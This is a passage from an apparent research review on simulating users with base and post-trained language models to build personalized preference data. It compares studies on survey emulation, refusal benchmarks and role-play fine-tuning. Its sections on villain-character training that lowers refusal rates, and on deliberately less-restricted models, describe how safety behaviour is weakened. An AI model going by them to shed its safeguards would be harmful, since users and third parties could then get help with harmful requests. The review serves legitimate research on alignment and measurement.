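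The researchers tested base and post-trained versions of three models on both tasks: Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and two sizes of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. They used 59 questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality, each with four possible answers. The models answered for the general public and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes. For emulation, each model wrote 100 free-form answers per question without seeing the options, and another language model assigned each answer to an option. Those assignments matched a human team member's on 74% of a sample.

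These are the average errors in Wasserstein distance:

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The base model was better at emulation in every pair and for every group. The post-trained model was better at estimation, though only barely in the smallest pair. Two of the post-trained models had emulation errors above 0.582, the error from guessing that people choose all four answers equally often.

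Whether the base models beat a guess of equal shares depends on the measure. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated shares, regardless of how far apart the answers are on the scale. By this measure, the base models beat equal shares in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They placed people in roughly the right part of the scale but often got the exact shares wrong.

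A developer who only needs to know what share of a group holds each preference would do better to ask a post-trained model for an estimate. Olmo 3 32B's estimates were more accurate than any base model's emulation, and Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had an error of just 0.267.

The post-trained models emulated people badly because they kept giving nearly the same answer. Their answers to a question had 8 to 14 times as much overlap in word pairs as the base models' answers, even though the sampling settings encouraged variety. Repetition can make groups look further apart than they are. If 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats agree with a statement, a model that always gives each group's majority answer will show 100% and 0% agreement. The post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70%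 of their real size. The base models were also better at showing which groups differed most.

Both errors would damage personalized data. Suppose fans of crude humor pick the dirty joke 50 percentage points more often than other people. A base model that shrank this difference as it did the economic ones would show a gap of 35 points. That would look like softening from safety training, even though safety training didn't cause it. The simulated version of Frank's prim sister would also be too tolerant of dirty jokes.

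The results also provide a partial test of whether post-training distorts the right more than the left. Subtracting each base model's emulation error from that of its post-trained version gives the error that post-training added:

| Model | Very liberal | Very conservative | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.119 | 0.518 | 0.095 | 0.198 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.090 | 0.170 |
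| Olmo 3 32B | 0.123 | 0.270 | 0.165 | 0.157 |

Post-training added more error for the right-wing group in five of the six comparisons, though the difference was tiny in one of them. These models exaggerated differences between groups, so they may have made a conservative like Ray too extreme on economic questions. The extra error therefore does not show that post-training softened right-wing views.

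### Why SimBench ranks post-trained models first

*SimBench* tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, and its ranking seems to contradict these results. Its score is

S = 100 × (1 − the model's error / the error of guessing equal shares)

where both errors are total variation distances and the second is an average over the dataset. A perfect model scores 100, and guessing equal shares scores 0 on average. The best post-trained model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, while the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.90.

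One reason is that the researchers queried the two kinds of model differently. They asked post-trained models to state the percentage of the group that would choose each answer, which is estimation. For base models, they used the next-token probability of each option's letter. These probabilities are the shares of each answer the model would give if sampled many times, so this is close to emulation. When the researchers also used token probabilities for post-trained models, the scores dropped sharply, often far below zero. The ranking therefore compares the two kinds of model, each on the task that suits it.

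The two leaders also differ in size, developer and training data, and Anthropic has not released a base version of Claude. Comparing the base and post-trained versions of the same model is fairer. Post-training raised the score of Qwen2.5 72B from 13.34 to 27.61 and that of OLMo 2 32B from 15.90 to 18.32, but lowered that of OLMo 2 7B from 2.56 to −21.36.

The effect of post-training also depended on how much people disagreed. The researchers measured disagreement with normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all the answers are equally popular:

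H = −(sum of p × log p over the answers) / log(number of answers)

Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and post-training made models worse when the entropy of people's answers was above about 0.8. With two possible answers, that is a split of about 76 to 24.

This result applies differently to a whole population and to Frank. If 30% of all users prefer the dirty joke, the entropy is 0.88, in the range where base models did better. But if 95% of men who love vulgar jokes would choose it, the entropy is only 0.29, and the post-trained model should do better unless its safety training interferes. The more a persona reveals about someone's taste, the less the people who fit it disagree. Post-trained models may therefore do better with detailed personas, at least for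 tastes that safety training does not discourage.

The base models' advantage on divisive questions may also be partly an artifact, rather than evidence that they capture the diversity of human opinion. A model with no information about people's opinions that spreads its probability evenly across the answers will look accurate whenever people are evenly split. Since the score divides by an average over the whole dataset, such a model scores high on those questions and low on others.

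The researchers used a statistical model to divide the effect of post-training in two. They attribute a gain of 6.46 points to benefits such as better instruction following, and a loss of 1.74 points to less varied output. This division assumes they have controlled for every other difference between base and post-trained models, including how the models were queried.

### Training a base model to be a user

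A developer can also post-train a base model to write the user's messages instead of the chatbot's. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this with two small Llama base models, using 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. The resulting models, called UserLM, receive a short summary of what the user wants, write the user's messages, and determine when the conversation ends.

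Simulated users trained from base models had lower perplexity than those trained from post-trained models. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.42 on the user messages in PRISM, which it had not been trained on. Among the versions trained from post-trained models, the larger one did worse, at 27.25 compared with 18.45.

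But without this extra training, the base models predicted users' messages worse than their post-trained versions did. On PRISM, the 8B base model had a perplexity of 40.86, compared with 36.29 for the post-trained one. The gap was much wider for the 1B models, at 53.54 for the base model and 20.80 for the post-trained one. Post-trained models may do better because they have seen many examples of requests to a chatbot. So a developer who wants to simulate Frank's messages to a chatbot can't assume that an ordinary base model will write them more realistically than a post-trained one.

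UserLM-8b was much better than GPT-4o at staying in the role of a user. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A real user who wanted to know would not supply it. UserLM-8b withheld the answer in 94% of cases and GPT-4o in 39%.

A chatbot solved 57.4% of coding and math problems when UserLM-8b played the user and 74.6% when GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they did not have people work through the same problems. UserLM-8b also added demands that were not in the task much more often than GPT-4o did, which may explain some of the failures.

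UserLM imitates a general population of users, and the researchers leave personas to future work. They warn that it may produce more toxic language than a post-trained model, since its base model probably had no safety training. That could help simulate Frank, but the researchers did not measure whether UserLM writes crude messages as often as real users do.

### Where the argument is weak

The base models that researchers have tested rarely refuse. Lyman and colleagues found refusals in only about 2% of base models' answers. But base models can still encounter refusals in their training data. The web now contains many chatbot conversations, and a model trained on them could continue a request for a racist joke with an apology, because that is what usually comes next in those conversations. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions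 text written by language models as one kind of training data that may not reflect how people behave. Naous and colleagues say only that most of a base model's training text could be human-written. Lu and colleagues also found traces of a helpful character in two base models.

A prompt that looks like a chatbot conversation is the most likely to bring out these habits. An interview or a forum thread should bring them out less often. A developer can test this by giving the same base model Frank's persona in each format and counting the apologies.

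A developer may also filter toxic text out before the first stage of training. A filter that drops every page containing an obscene word would remove Frank's favorite jokes along with hate speech. The resulting base model wouldn't refuse to tell a dirty joke, but it might tell it badly or choose a clean one because it had seen so few dirty ones. Prompting couldn't restore text the model had never read. None of the studies here compared base models trained with and without such a filter, so the size of the effect on simulated users is unknown.

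Base models are also hard to direct. Anthis and colleagues warn that a base model given the start of an online survey may continue it as a web page or the appendix of a paper, instead of answering as a respondent. Moon and colleagues had trouble getting base models to write life stories for people with specified traits, because the stories sometimes contradicted those traits, so they used a post-trained model for these stories. If a developer did the same for Frank, the post-trained model could make him milder in his life story, before a base model played him.

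In Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests, 13 to 21% of the base models' answers were unusable on average. Like refusals, these would be missing records in a preference dataset.

Preference pairs are a particular problem because the model has to choose between two answers it is shown, and models often favor an option for its position or label. Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided showing options for this reason. When they did test that format, the base version of Qwen3 14B did little better than guessing equal shares. The developer could show each pair in both orders and average the results. The interviewer could instead tell one joke at a time and let Frank react freely, but then another model has to turn his reactions into ratings, and a safety-trained one might understate them.

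Emulating a group is also easier than playing one consistent person. Suppose a base model picks the dirty joke in 70 of 100 samples as Frank. Frank might really be that changeable, or the model's uncertainty about what sort of man he is might lead it to play a different one each time. We can't tell which from the samples alone. Moon and colleagues examined a related problem by measuring how answers to different questions correlate. On the biomedical survey, the correlations in the best simulation differed from the human ones by 1.07, while those in two halves of the human sample differed from each other by 0.42. A personalized preference model depends on such correlations because it uses a few of Frank's choices to predict the rest.

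Developers of the most capable models rarely release the base versions, so Grief-Albert and colleagues could not test whether their results hold for base models of that capability. This matters because larger models simulated people better in *SimBench*, whether or not they were post-trained. Moon and colleagues point out that every post-trained model began as a base model, so a company that kept its base model could use it. Outside researchers usually have to use smaller ones.

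None of these studies compared base and post-trained models on offensive tastes, which is the largest gap in the evidence. They covered food, medicine and the economy, or had simulated users solve coding problems. *SimBench* comes closest, since its datasets include ratings of jokes, endorsement of manipulative behavior and belief in conspiracy theories. The five best models, all post-trained, did very poorly on these, often worse than guessing that people chose each answer equally often. The researchers suggest that alignment training may be responsible, but they do not report how base models did on each dataset.

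There are reasons to doubt that explanation. In a regression that combined base and post-trained models, joke ratings were the hardest of the 20 datasets to predict, so humor may be difficult for both kinds of model. The models were told only that the raters were visitors to a joke website. GPT-4.1 also scored 61.9 at predicting right-wing authoritarian attitudes, so a post-trained model can predict some unpopular views well. Comparing base and post-trained versions on the joke ratings, using token probabilities for both, would be an easy first test of whether base models are better at representing people like Frank.

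### Predicting the choice instead of playing the person

Instead of having a model role-play a user, a developer may be able to ask it to predict what the user would do. Anthis and colleagues recommend trying prompts that treat the model as an expert making such predictions. A post-trained model's tendency to give helpful answers distorts its role-play, but a helpful answer to a request for a prediction is an accurate one. The researchers expect this advantage to grow as developers train models more heavily to follow instructions, though they aren't certain it will.

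Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. They prompted it to predict how people would respond to various messages. Its predictions scored 91% on a measure of correlation adjusted for measurement error, compared with 84% for members of the public. But GPT-4 was predicting average effects on large samples, not individual choices. In another study, by Manning and colleagues, models that stated distributions directly were "wildly inaccurate".

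Prediction accuracy can also vary between groups. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates had an error of 0.195 for very liberal people and 0.342 for very conservative people. Guessing equal shares would have given errors of 0.768 and 0.498, so Claude reduced the error by about 75% for the very liberal group but only 31% for the very conservative group. The questions covered a single subject, but a developer should still check predictions for each group before relying on them.

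A developer can record a prediction in a preference dataset as a probability instead of a single choice, which would hide the model's uncertainty. If the model predicts that 90% of men like Frank would pick the dirty joke, the developer can train the reward model to output that probability. But the probability describes men who fit the persona, not Frank himself. Nine in ten such men may always want the dirty joke while the tenth never does. To personalize a model for the real Frank, the developer still needs some of his own choices to find out which kind he is.

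Safety training can still affect a model's predictions. Some of the models that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested refused to predict, and a model that always answers might underestimate how many people like cruel jokes.

Predicting which joke Frank would pick also doesn't produce his side of a conversation, and it is of little use if both jokes are clean. A developer could have a base model write his messages and the dirtier jokes, then have a post-trained model predict his choice. Each model would then do the task it has done better in tests so far, but those tests didn't include anyone with Frank's tastes.

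## Less restricted models, fine-tuned simulators and real respondents

Base models are one alternative to an ordinary safety-trained simulator, and the others fix different parts of the process. A preference pair needs two answers that differ in how well they suit the user's taste, and a choice between them. An alternative that corrects the choice can still leave both answers too mild.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What may remain | Main cost |
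|---|---|---|---|
| Use a post-trained model that refuses less | Missing records | Softening, or crudeness in every persona | The model may also help with harmful requests |
| Train a model to play one character | The character's voice | Errors in choices | Weaker safety |
| Train a base model on many people's answers | Too little variety, overconfidence | Tastes missing from the training data | Access to a base model and to real answers |
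| Generate pairs from survey answers | Which answer the person prefers | Answers that are too mild | A survey that asks about the taste |
| Pay real people to choose | The choice itself | Mild answers, reluctance to be honest | A dollar or more per choice |

### Models that refuse less

Nous Research, which develops open models, calls its Hermes series "neutrally-aligned". Its *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) contrasts the series with popular commercial models, which may refuse instructions on moral grounds. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measures refusals with the team's own test, RefusalBench. The team identified 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was a refusal. Models score higher for refusing less, except in three categories where refusing raises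 the score: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

The largest Hermes 4 model scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering and 43.2 when it did not. Nous built it on Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 21.7, so the extra training made a large difference. xAI's Grok 4 scored 51.3, GPT-4o scored 17.7 and GPT-5 scored 11.3. These scores date from August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

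RefusalBench doesn't measure how well a model plays anyone. Teknium and colleagues also ran two tests that come closer: EQBench3, which covers emotional understanding, and a creative writing test. These are the results for models that reasoned first:

| Model | RefusalBench | EQBench3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 | 77.2 | 61.6 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 59.5 | 84.7 | 77.5 |
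| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 | 85.5 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34.3 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | 86.5 | 80.3 |
| Cogito 405B | 15.4 | 67.2 | 67.4 |

The smallest Hermes had the best RefusalBench score and the worst creative writing score. DeepSeek R1 did far worse than the largest Hermes on RefusalBench but slightly better on both writing tests. The models differ in size and much else, and neither writing test compares a character with a real person. Still, the table gives no reason to expect a model to portray people better just because it refuses less.

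The report's evidence on role-play is qualitative and comes from Hermes's own developer. The researchers say that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often added disclaimers about being an AI even when a prompt was clearly fictional, while Hermes more often stayed in character. DeepSeek R1 tended to narrate a scene like the host of a role-playing game instead of speaking as the character.

A less restricted model might also become cruder in every role. Suppose the real Frank picks the dirty joke 90% of the time and his prim sister picks it 5% of the time. A safety-trained simulator might give 60% and 5%, and a less restricted one 90% and 50%. The less restricted model gets Frank right but his sister wrong, so the gap between them is 40 points, compared with 55 for the safety-trained model and 85 for the real people. A personalized preference model would therefore learn less about how the two differ.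 Developers have to test mild personas too, to see whether a less restricted model is more accurate or just cruder.

A company that trains its own models could keep an internal version that follows instructions but has had no refusal training. This version would probably keep to a format better than a base model. It could still soften Frank if its raters had favored gentle answers. The company would also have to keep the model from outsiders, so no one outside the company could check how well it played anyone.

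### Training a model for one character

Developers can also train a model on a character's dialogue. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B, making one model for each of 95 characters. The average role-play score, based on how closely a model's wording overlapped with reference answers, rose from 19.6 to 27.3. The models also became less safe, refusing an average of 74.8% of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 98.5% for the original.

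Refusal rates fell the most in models trained as villains. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of the requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9%, and the Queen Catherine model refused 94.0%.

Some of this loss does not come from portraying the character faithfully. In one example, a model playing Po, the good-natured hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, used his playful tone to justify harmful actions, which Po would not do. Training a model on Frank's messages might likewise make it more willing to help with crimes that Frank would never commit. This matters less for a simulated user than for a public chatbot because the simulator talks only to the developer's own systems, but the developer has to make sure it isn't used elsewhere.

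Zhao and colleagues also propose a way to preserve safety during role training. Their method finds the training examples that would push the model toward unsafe behavior more than toward the character, and keeps the model close to its original behavior on those examples. They tested it on ten characters with three sets of harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate was 95.1% before any role training, 73.0% after ordinary role training and 87.1% after training with the new method. The role-play score was about the same with either kind of training (26.6 and 26.9).

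That method might soften a user like Frank. It flagged 41% of Gaston's examples but only 20% of Hawking's, and Gaston's flagged lines were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest. If a character is meant to be abrasive, keeping the model to its original manner on those lines could make him too polite. A word-overlap score averaged over ten characters might not show this.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, tested whether portraying characters better necessarily makes a model less safe. Their first comparison, of nine finished models, can't settle this because they converted each model's safety and role-play scores into two shares that add up to one, so one share has to fall whenever the other rises. Their training experiment is better evidence. They labeled 21 of the same 95 characters as villains and trained Llama 3 8B on mixtures with 0 to 50% villain dialogue.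 With more villain dialogue, the model scored higher on knowledge of its role, style and the social behavior of negative characters, and lower on questions about offensiveness and bias. The safety questions were multiple-choice, so they test how the model judges such content more than what it writes.

The trade-off is not fixed, however. The researchers also trained models to state, before each reply, how safe and how true to the character the reply should be. In a further version, they added training on risky combinations of villain and question, keeping only the answers that scored high on safety. These are the results for a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI:

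| Training | Role-play overall | Negative characters | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary role training | 0.673 | 0.543 | 0.645 |
| With stated targets | 0.711 | 0.551 | 0.680 |
| With stated targets and added risky cases | 0.644 | 0.503 | 0.722 |

Stating the targets improved every score. Adding the risky cases raised safety again but left the model worse at role-play than ordinary training had. With Llama 3 8B, the added cases improved role-play overall but lowered the score for negative characters from 0.396 to 0.376.

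When asked whether he feels remorse, a character who thrives on chaos replies that he never targets innocent lives for fun. Tang and colleagues count this as a successful example of the model adjusting to a harmful topic. In a simulated user, it would be a failure, because the reply gives the character scruples he may not have and could mislead a developer trying to learn what cruel users want.

### Restoring the range of answers

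Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tried to give a model the variety of a base model together with some of the reliability of a post-trained one. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, many of them records of individual people's opinions and ratings. Each training example contains a description of a task followed by a series of answers from the same source, such as one person's replies to a survey. Starting from a base model, they trained it to predict each answer from the description and the earlier answers. For the kth answer, y_k, training reduces

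loss = −log P(y_k | description, y_1, …, y_(k−1))

Suppose the description says only that a man is choosing between a dirty joke and a clean one, and 30% of the men in the data choose the dirty one. The average loss on the first answer is lowest when the model gives the dirty joke a probability of 30%. If a man has already chosen three dirty jokes, the average loss on his next answer is lowest when that probability is much higher. The model therefore learns to start from the population's rate and then adapt to the individual, as a simulator for personalized data must.

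Ordinary post-training often damages this ability. Across three model families, Sorensen and colleagues found that it significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. On seven held-out datasets, mostly of human answers, Spectrum Tuning matched the real distribution better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in one. The tuned models also put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about 50% for the base models, so the method corrects much of the base models' trouble with format.

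The results were mixed on the task closest to personalization, which was to predict which chatbot answer a particular person preferred after seeing up to three of that person's earlier choices:

| Accuracy | Base | Ordinary post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.0% | 44.6% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 52.0% | 46.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0% | 39.5% | 38.9% |

Models trained with Spectrum Tuning were never the most accurate, but their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. For Gemma, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02, compared with 0.19 after ordinary post-training. A developer who records each prediction as a probability would get much more reliable probabilities from the Spectrum-tuned model.

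Spectrum Tuning could also help with writing the answers. On 22 tasks whose answers a program could check, Gemma produced about 40 different valid answers in 100 attempts after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 6 after ordinary post-training. That variety would help a developer who needs two jokes that differ in vulgarity. The tuned models were less reliable at meeting precise requirements, such as a limit of five words.

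None of the main tests measured refusals or offensive tastes. The tuned model should not inherit the refusals that ordinary post-training produces, because its training starts from a base model. But it can learn how people with vulgar tastes make choices only if the training data include such people.

### Starting from real survey answers

A developer can use Frank's own answers to determine his preferences, instead of asking a model what he would choose. *PLURAL* applies this idea to the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. The researchers selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live. For each respondent and group of questions, a language model wrote a realistic request for advice, an answer that fitted the respondent's views and an answer that opposed them. A second prompt expanded both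 answers into full chatbot responses. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs.

An experiment on simulating people from India compared this method with training on generated personas. The researchers trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 5,000 pairs made from survey answers, and another on about 5,000 pairs made the same way from model-written personas that mentioned India. They then had each version respond to everyday dilemmas and compared its average scores on nine cultural dimensions, each rated from 1 to 7, with published scores for India.

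| Training data | Average error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| Generated personas | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| Survey answers, same amount | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| Survey answers, all the Indian data | 0.943 | 27.7% |

The two sets of 5,000 came from the same writing process, so the advantage probably comes from the survey. But the result covers only one country, and the published scores describe middle managers. The model moved closer to a national average, which doesn't show that it represented individual Indians better.

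A safety-trained model can soften the answers it writes even when the data is grounded in a survey. *PLURAL* used GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to write its preference pairs. If a respondent believes that men have more right to jobs than women, the preferred answer should argue for that. A hesitant argument would still match the survey answer, but the reward model would learn that this person likes hesitant arguments. If the model refused to write the argument, there would be no usable pair. The researchers read 50 pairs and judged that 98% followed the survey answers, but this check can't detect an argument that takes the right side too weakly.

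After training on the survey data, the error on gender egalitarianism hardly changed on average across the five countries tested. The researchers suspect a conflict with safety norms, since matching some countries more closely could mean endorsing unequal rights to work. The writers may have softened the answers, or Llama's own post-training may have kept it from learning from them. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but a developer could do so by having a base model write the same answers and checking whether the error fell.

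The models trained for the five countries were also too similar, differing from one another only 18% as much as the countries did. Training them to imitate the preferred answers, without using the rejected ones, raised this to as much as 30%. A model can therefore lose much of the variety in its training data even when the data is accurate.

### Asking real people

Real people can choose for themselves. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues let participants in five countries write their own prompts. They asked participants to talk about something important to them or something that represented their values, such as work, religion, family or politics. These instructions suit ordinary opinions and partisan views but are less likely to reveal what kind of joke Frank wants.

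In *PLURAL*, training on people's real choices improved models less consistently than training on survey-based data. Training on 53,988 pairs of real choices from India, taken from Community Alignment, gave moderate gains, and training on 32,648 from Brazil gave none. About 18,000 survey-based pairs for each country helped in both. Indian evaluators who compared the two models chose the survey-based model's answer as more typical of their country 62% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 52%, which could be chance. These tests measured national values, so they don't show which dataset better predicts a person's own choices.

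Cost and recruitment limit the human data developers can collect. At Lambert's estimated prices, half a million human choices would cost at least $500,000. Even with enough money, developers can't always recruit the people they need. *PLURAL* could not recruit enough evaluators in Malaysia or Zimbabwe through Prolific, an online service for hiring study participants. Of its 68 Indian evaluators, 53 were men and 52 were under 30.

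Even the real Frank can't show his taste if a safety-trained model wrote both jokes and made them clean. People may also hide their preferences. Survey respondents tend to overstate what others approve of and understate what others condemn, which researchers call social desirability bias. Frank may tell a stranger that he likes dirty jokes, but a man who wants an ethnic group mocked has more reason to lie, especially when an interviewer asks him face to face, as in the Integrated Values Survey. Data built on such a survey would contain his false answer, even if a model wrote it up faithfully.

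Anonymous online forms reduce the embarrassment. Asking respondents what other people think can reduce it further, but it records their impressions of others instead of their own preferences. For example, one Japanese evaluator wrote that Japan valued harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression.

A list experiment lets people reveal a view without admitting it individually. The researcher shows half of the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "I enjoy jokes that mock ethnic groups." Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, the difference suggests that about 30% of people enjoy such jokes. With 1,000 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a direct question to all 2,000. A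 developer could use the result to check whether a dataset contains too few people with this taste. The result doesn't identify those people, so it can't help a personalized preference model learn what any one of them likes.

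## Whether a personalized model should learn offensive or harmful tastes

Suppose a developer has an accurate record of what Frank and a thousand other people prefer, and has to decide whether a personalized model should learn the preferences that are crude, cruel or self-destructive. "Learning" a preference can mean recording it, predicting choices from it or satisfying it, and an argument that justifies one may not justify the others.

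### Recording, predicting and satisfying

Recording a taste means storing that a user has it, as a preference pair or a line in a profile. Predicting means using such records to work out which of two answers the user would choose. Satisfying means producing the answer the user would choose. A doctor who notes that a patient craves opioids and expects him to ask for more has recorded and predicted the craving, but she can still refuse to prescribe the drugs.

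Software can keep these acts apart too. If R_u(a) is the score that a personalized preference model gives answer a for user u, a chatbot can choose

the answer a that maximizes R_u(a), among the answers the developer permits

The scores record how much the user likes each answer, and the developer sets limits through the list of permitted answers. Suppose a man wants a post that mocks an ethnic group. He scores that post 3, a sharp satire of politicians 1, and a mild joke 0. If the developer forbids the mocking post, the chatbot writes the satire, his second choice. If the developer instead edits his records so that the mild joke scores highest, he gets the answer he likes least, and the developer's record of his tastes is wrong.

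Some training methods make the separation harder. In direct preference optimization, the chatbot's own probabilities do the scoring:

R_u(a) = β × log(new probability of a / original probability of a) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and β sets how far the chatbot can move from its original behavior. A chatbot trained this way can represent Frank's preference for the dirty joke only by making that joke more likely relative to the clean one. A developer who wants to predict a taste without satisfying it therefore needs a separate reward model or a filter on the finished answers.

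### Premises and objections

The case for learning offensive or harmful tastes has four premises. A preference model should predict what people choose. A model that omits a taste is wrong about the people who have it. A system that has a record of a harmful wish is better able to refuse to fulfill it. Adults are entitled to like things that other people dislike.

The argument for learning offensive tastes is that a model meant to predict preferences should include them, just as a weather forecast should include unwelcome storms. The objection is that developers also use reward models as training targets, and a chatbot learns to produce whatever the target rewards. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) describes this process in image generators, which developers train against reward models that favor mainstream taste. The paper treats the resulting narrowness as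 a consequence of the objective, not a technical failure. A reward model that scored contempt highly would push a chatbot toward contempt in the same way.

A filter may not be enough to counter that pressure. Suppose that 0.1% of a chatbot's answers to one user are mockery that its filter fails to catch, and that these answers score 3 points above the rest. With a β of 0.5, optimal training multiplies their odds by exp(3/0.5), about 403, and they become 29% of the answers. The developer could avoid this by keeping two reward models, an accurate one for prediction and one for training that scores mockery no higher than anything else. Someone would still have to find the mockery in the training data, but people can inspect a fixed dataset before training starts, while a filter has to handle new text every day.

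*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the fullest defense of the premise about omission. Pooled ratings favor the majority, and the problem grows with the number of tastes. If people split 60 to 40 on three unrelated questions, a chatbot that always followed the majority would suit only about 22% of users on all three. Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning some people gain and nobody loses. That is plausible for tone or technical depth, but it fails when satisfying one person's taste hurts another. Gârbacea therefore limits personalization to behavior that mainly affects the user.

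Another objection is that a record of these tastes could be used to harm or exploit the user. An employer could hold a list of someone's favorite racist jokes against him, and a casino would pay for the names of people who can't stop betting. Kirk and colleagues included profiling among the risks of personalization in 2023, along with addiction and the reinforcement of a user's biases. Deleting the sensitive records gives only partial protection because, as Gârbacea points out, a system can infer politics, health or sexual orientation from preferences that look innocent. The objection is strongest against profiles tied to a name, which a developer doesn't need in order to learn how many people enjoy cruel jokes.

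A record can also help a system decline a request. "Tell me tonight's my night" is harmless from most people, but a record of a man's compulsive gambling gives a chatbot a reason not to encourage him. The same record would help someone who wanted to exploit him. Gârbacea warns that a model with information about a user's emotional weaknesses could choose the appeals most likely to work on him, or gradually shift his preferences toward whatever is profitable. Records can also lead a chatbot to refuse harmless requests, much as GPT-3.5 refused some users more often because of the football team they supported. And many harmful requests can be recognized without a record, such as a request for a post calling the user's neighbors vermin. Helping a system decline requests therefore justifies keeping a record only when the harm depends on who is asking.

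### Whether every taste deserves weight

Most people would let Frank have his jokes, but it is harder to say whether an adult's freedom to like what others dislike extends to wanting other people hurt or despised. Philosophers have debated this mainly as a question about how a society should count its members' preferences.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that society should satisfy people's preferences as far as it can, giving everyone's preferences equal weight. He made two exceptions. He replaced a person's mistaken preferences with the "true" ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that we take other people's preferences into account out of goodwill toward them,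 and goodwill toward a person doesn't require us to help them hurt someone else.

The strongest reply is that a theory based on preferences cannot discard one for its content without relying on some other moral theory. R. M. Hare's utilitarianism counts malicious preferences too, and relies on the victims' preferences to outweigh them. J. J. C. Smart (1973) imagined a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that other people exist and are suffering, and enjoys the thought. Smart thought this universe better than an empty one, since the man is happy and harms nobody. A man who reads a cruel joke alone is in nearly the same position. If Smart is right, malice is bad because of its effects, and a developer can deal with it by controlling what the chatbot produces. Even if Harsanyi is right, his argument is about which preferences deserve to be satisfied, and gives no reason to record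 that a man chose the clean joke when he chose the cruel one.

Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of something, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. In one of his examples, racists who aren't sick want scarce medicine to go to a white patient over a Black patient who needs it more. If a government counts their wish, the Black patient's chance of treatment depends partly on how much other people respect him. Dworkin concluded that this violates the equality that makes counting preferences attractive, and he described it as a form of double counting.

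H. L. A. Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that nobody is counted twice. Each racist has one preference and it counts once, so the result must be wrong for some other reason. Dworkin's rule also excludes kind wishes, such as a childless man's hope that the town will build a playground. The rule is also hard to apply to preference pairs. A man who picks an ethnic joke may want a laugh, which is personal, or want the group looked down on, which is external, and the pair shows only his choice. Dworkin acknowledged that the two kinds of preference can be inseparable, as when a white student prefers white classmates.

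In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), Robert Goodin compared two ways a society can screen preferences. An input filter removes some preferences before they are added up. An output filter, such as a constitutional right, blocks certain results whatever people prefer. Goodin defended input filters partly because people already filter their own preferences. For example, a citizen who has to justify a choice in public may set aside a spiteful motive that would influence him in private.

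One reply is that it matters who does the laundering. A man exercises judgment when he sets aside his own spite, but if a developer deletes it for him, the developer overrules him and may also delete opinions that are merely unpopular. People also talk to chatbots mostly in private, where they may not want to launder their preferences. For records and predictions, an output filter seems better because it leaves the description of the user intact. In training, however, a chatbot optimized against an accurate score can learn to get past the output filter. The arrangement with two reward models uses an input filter only for training.

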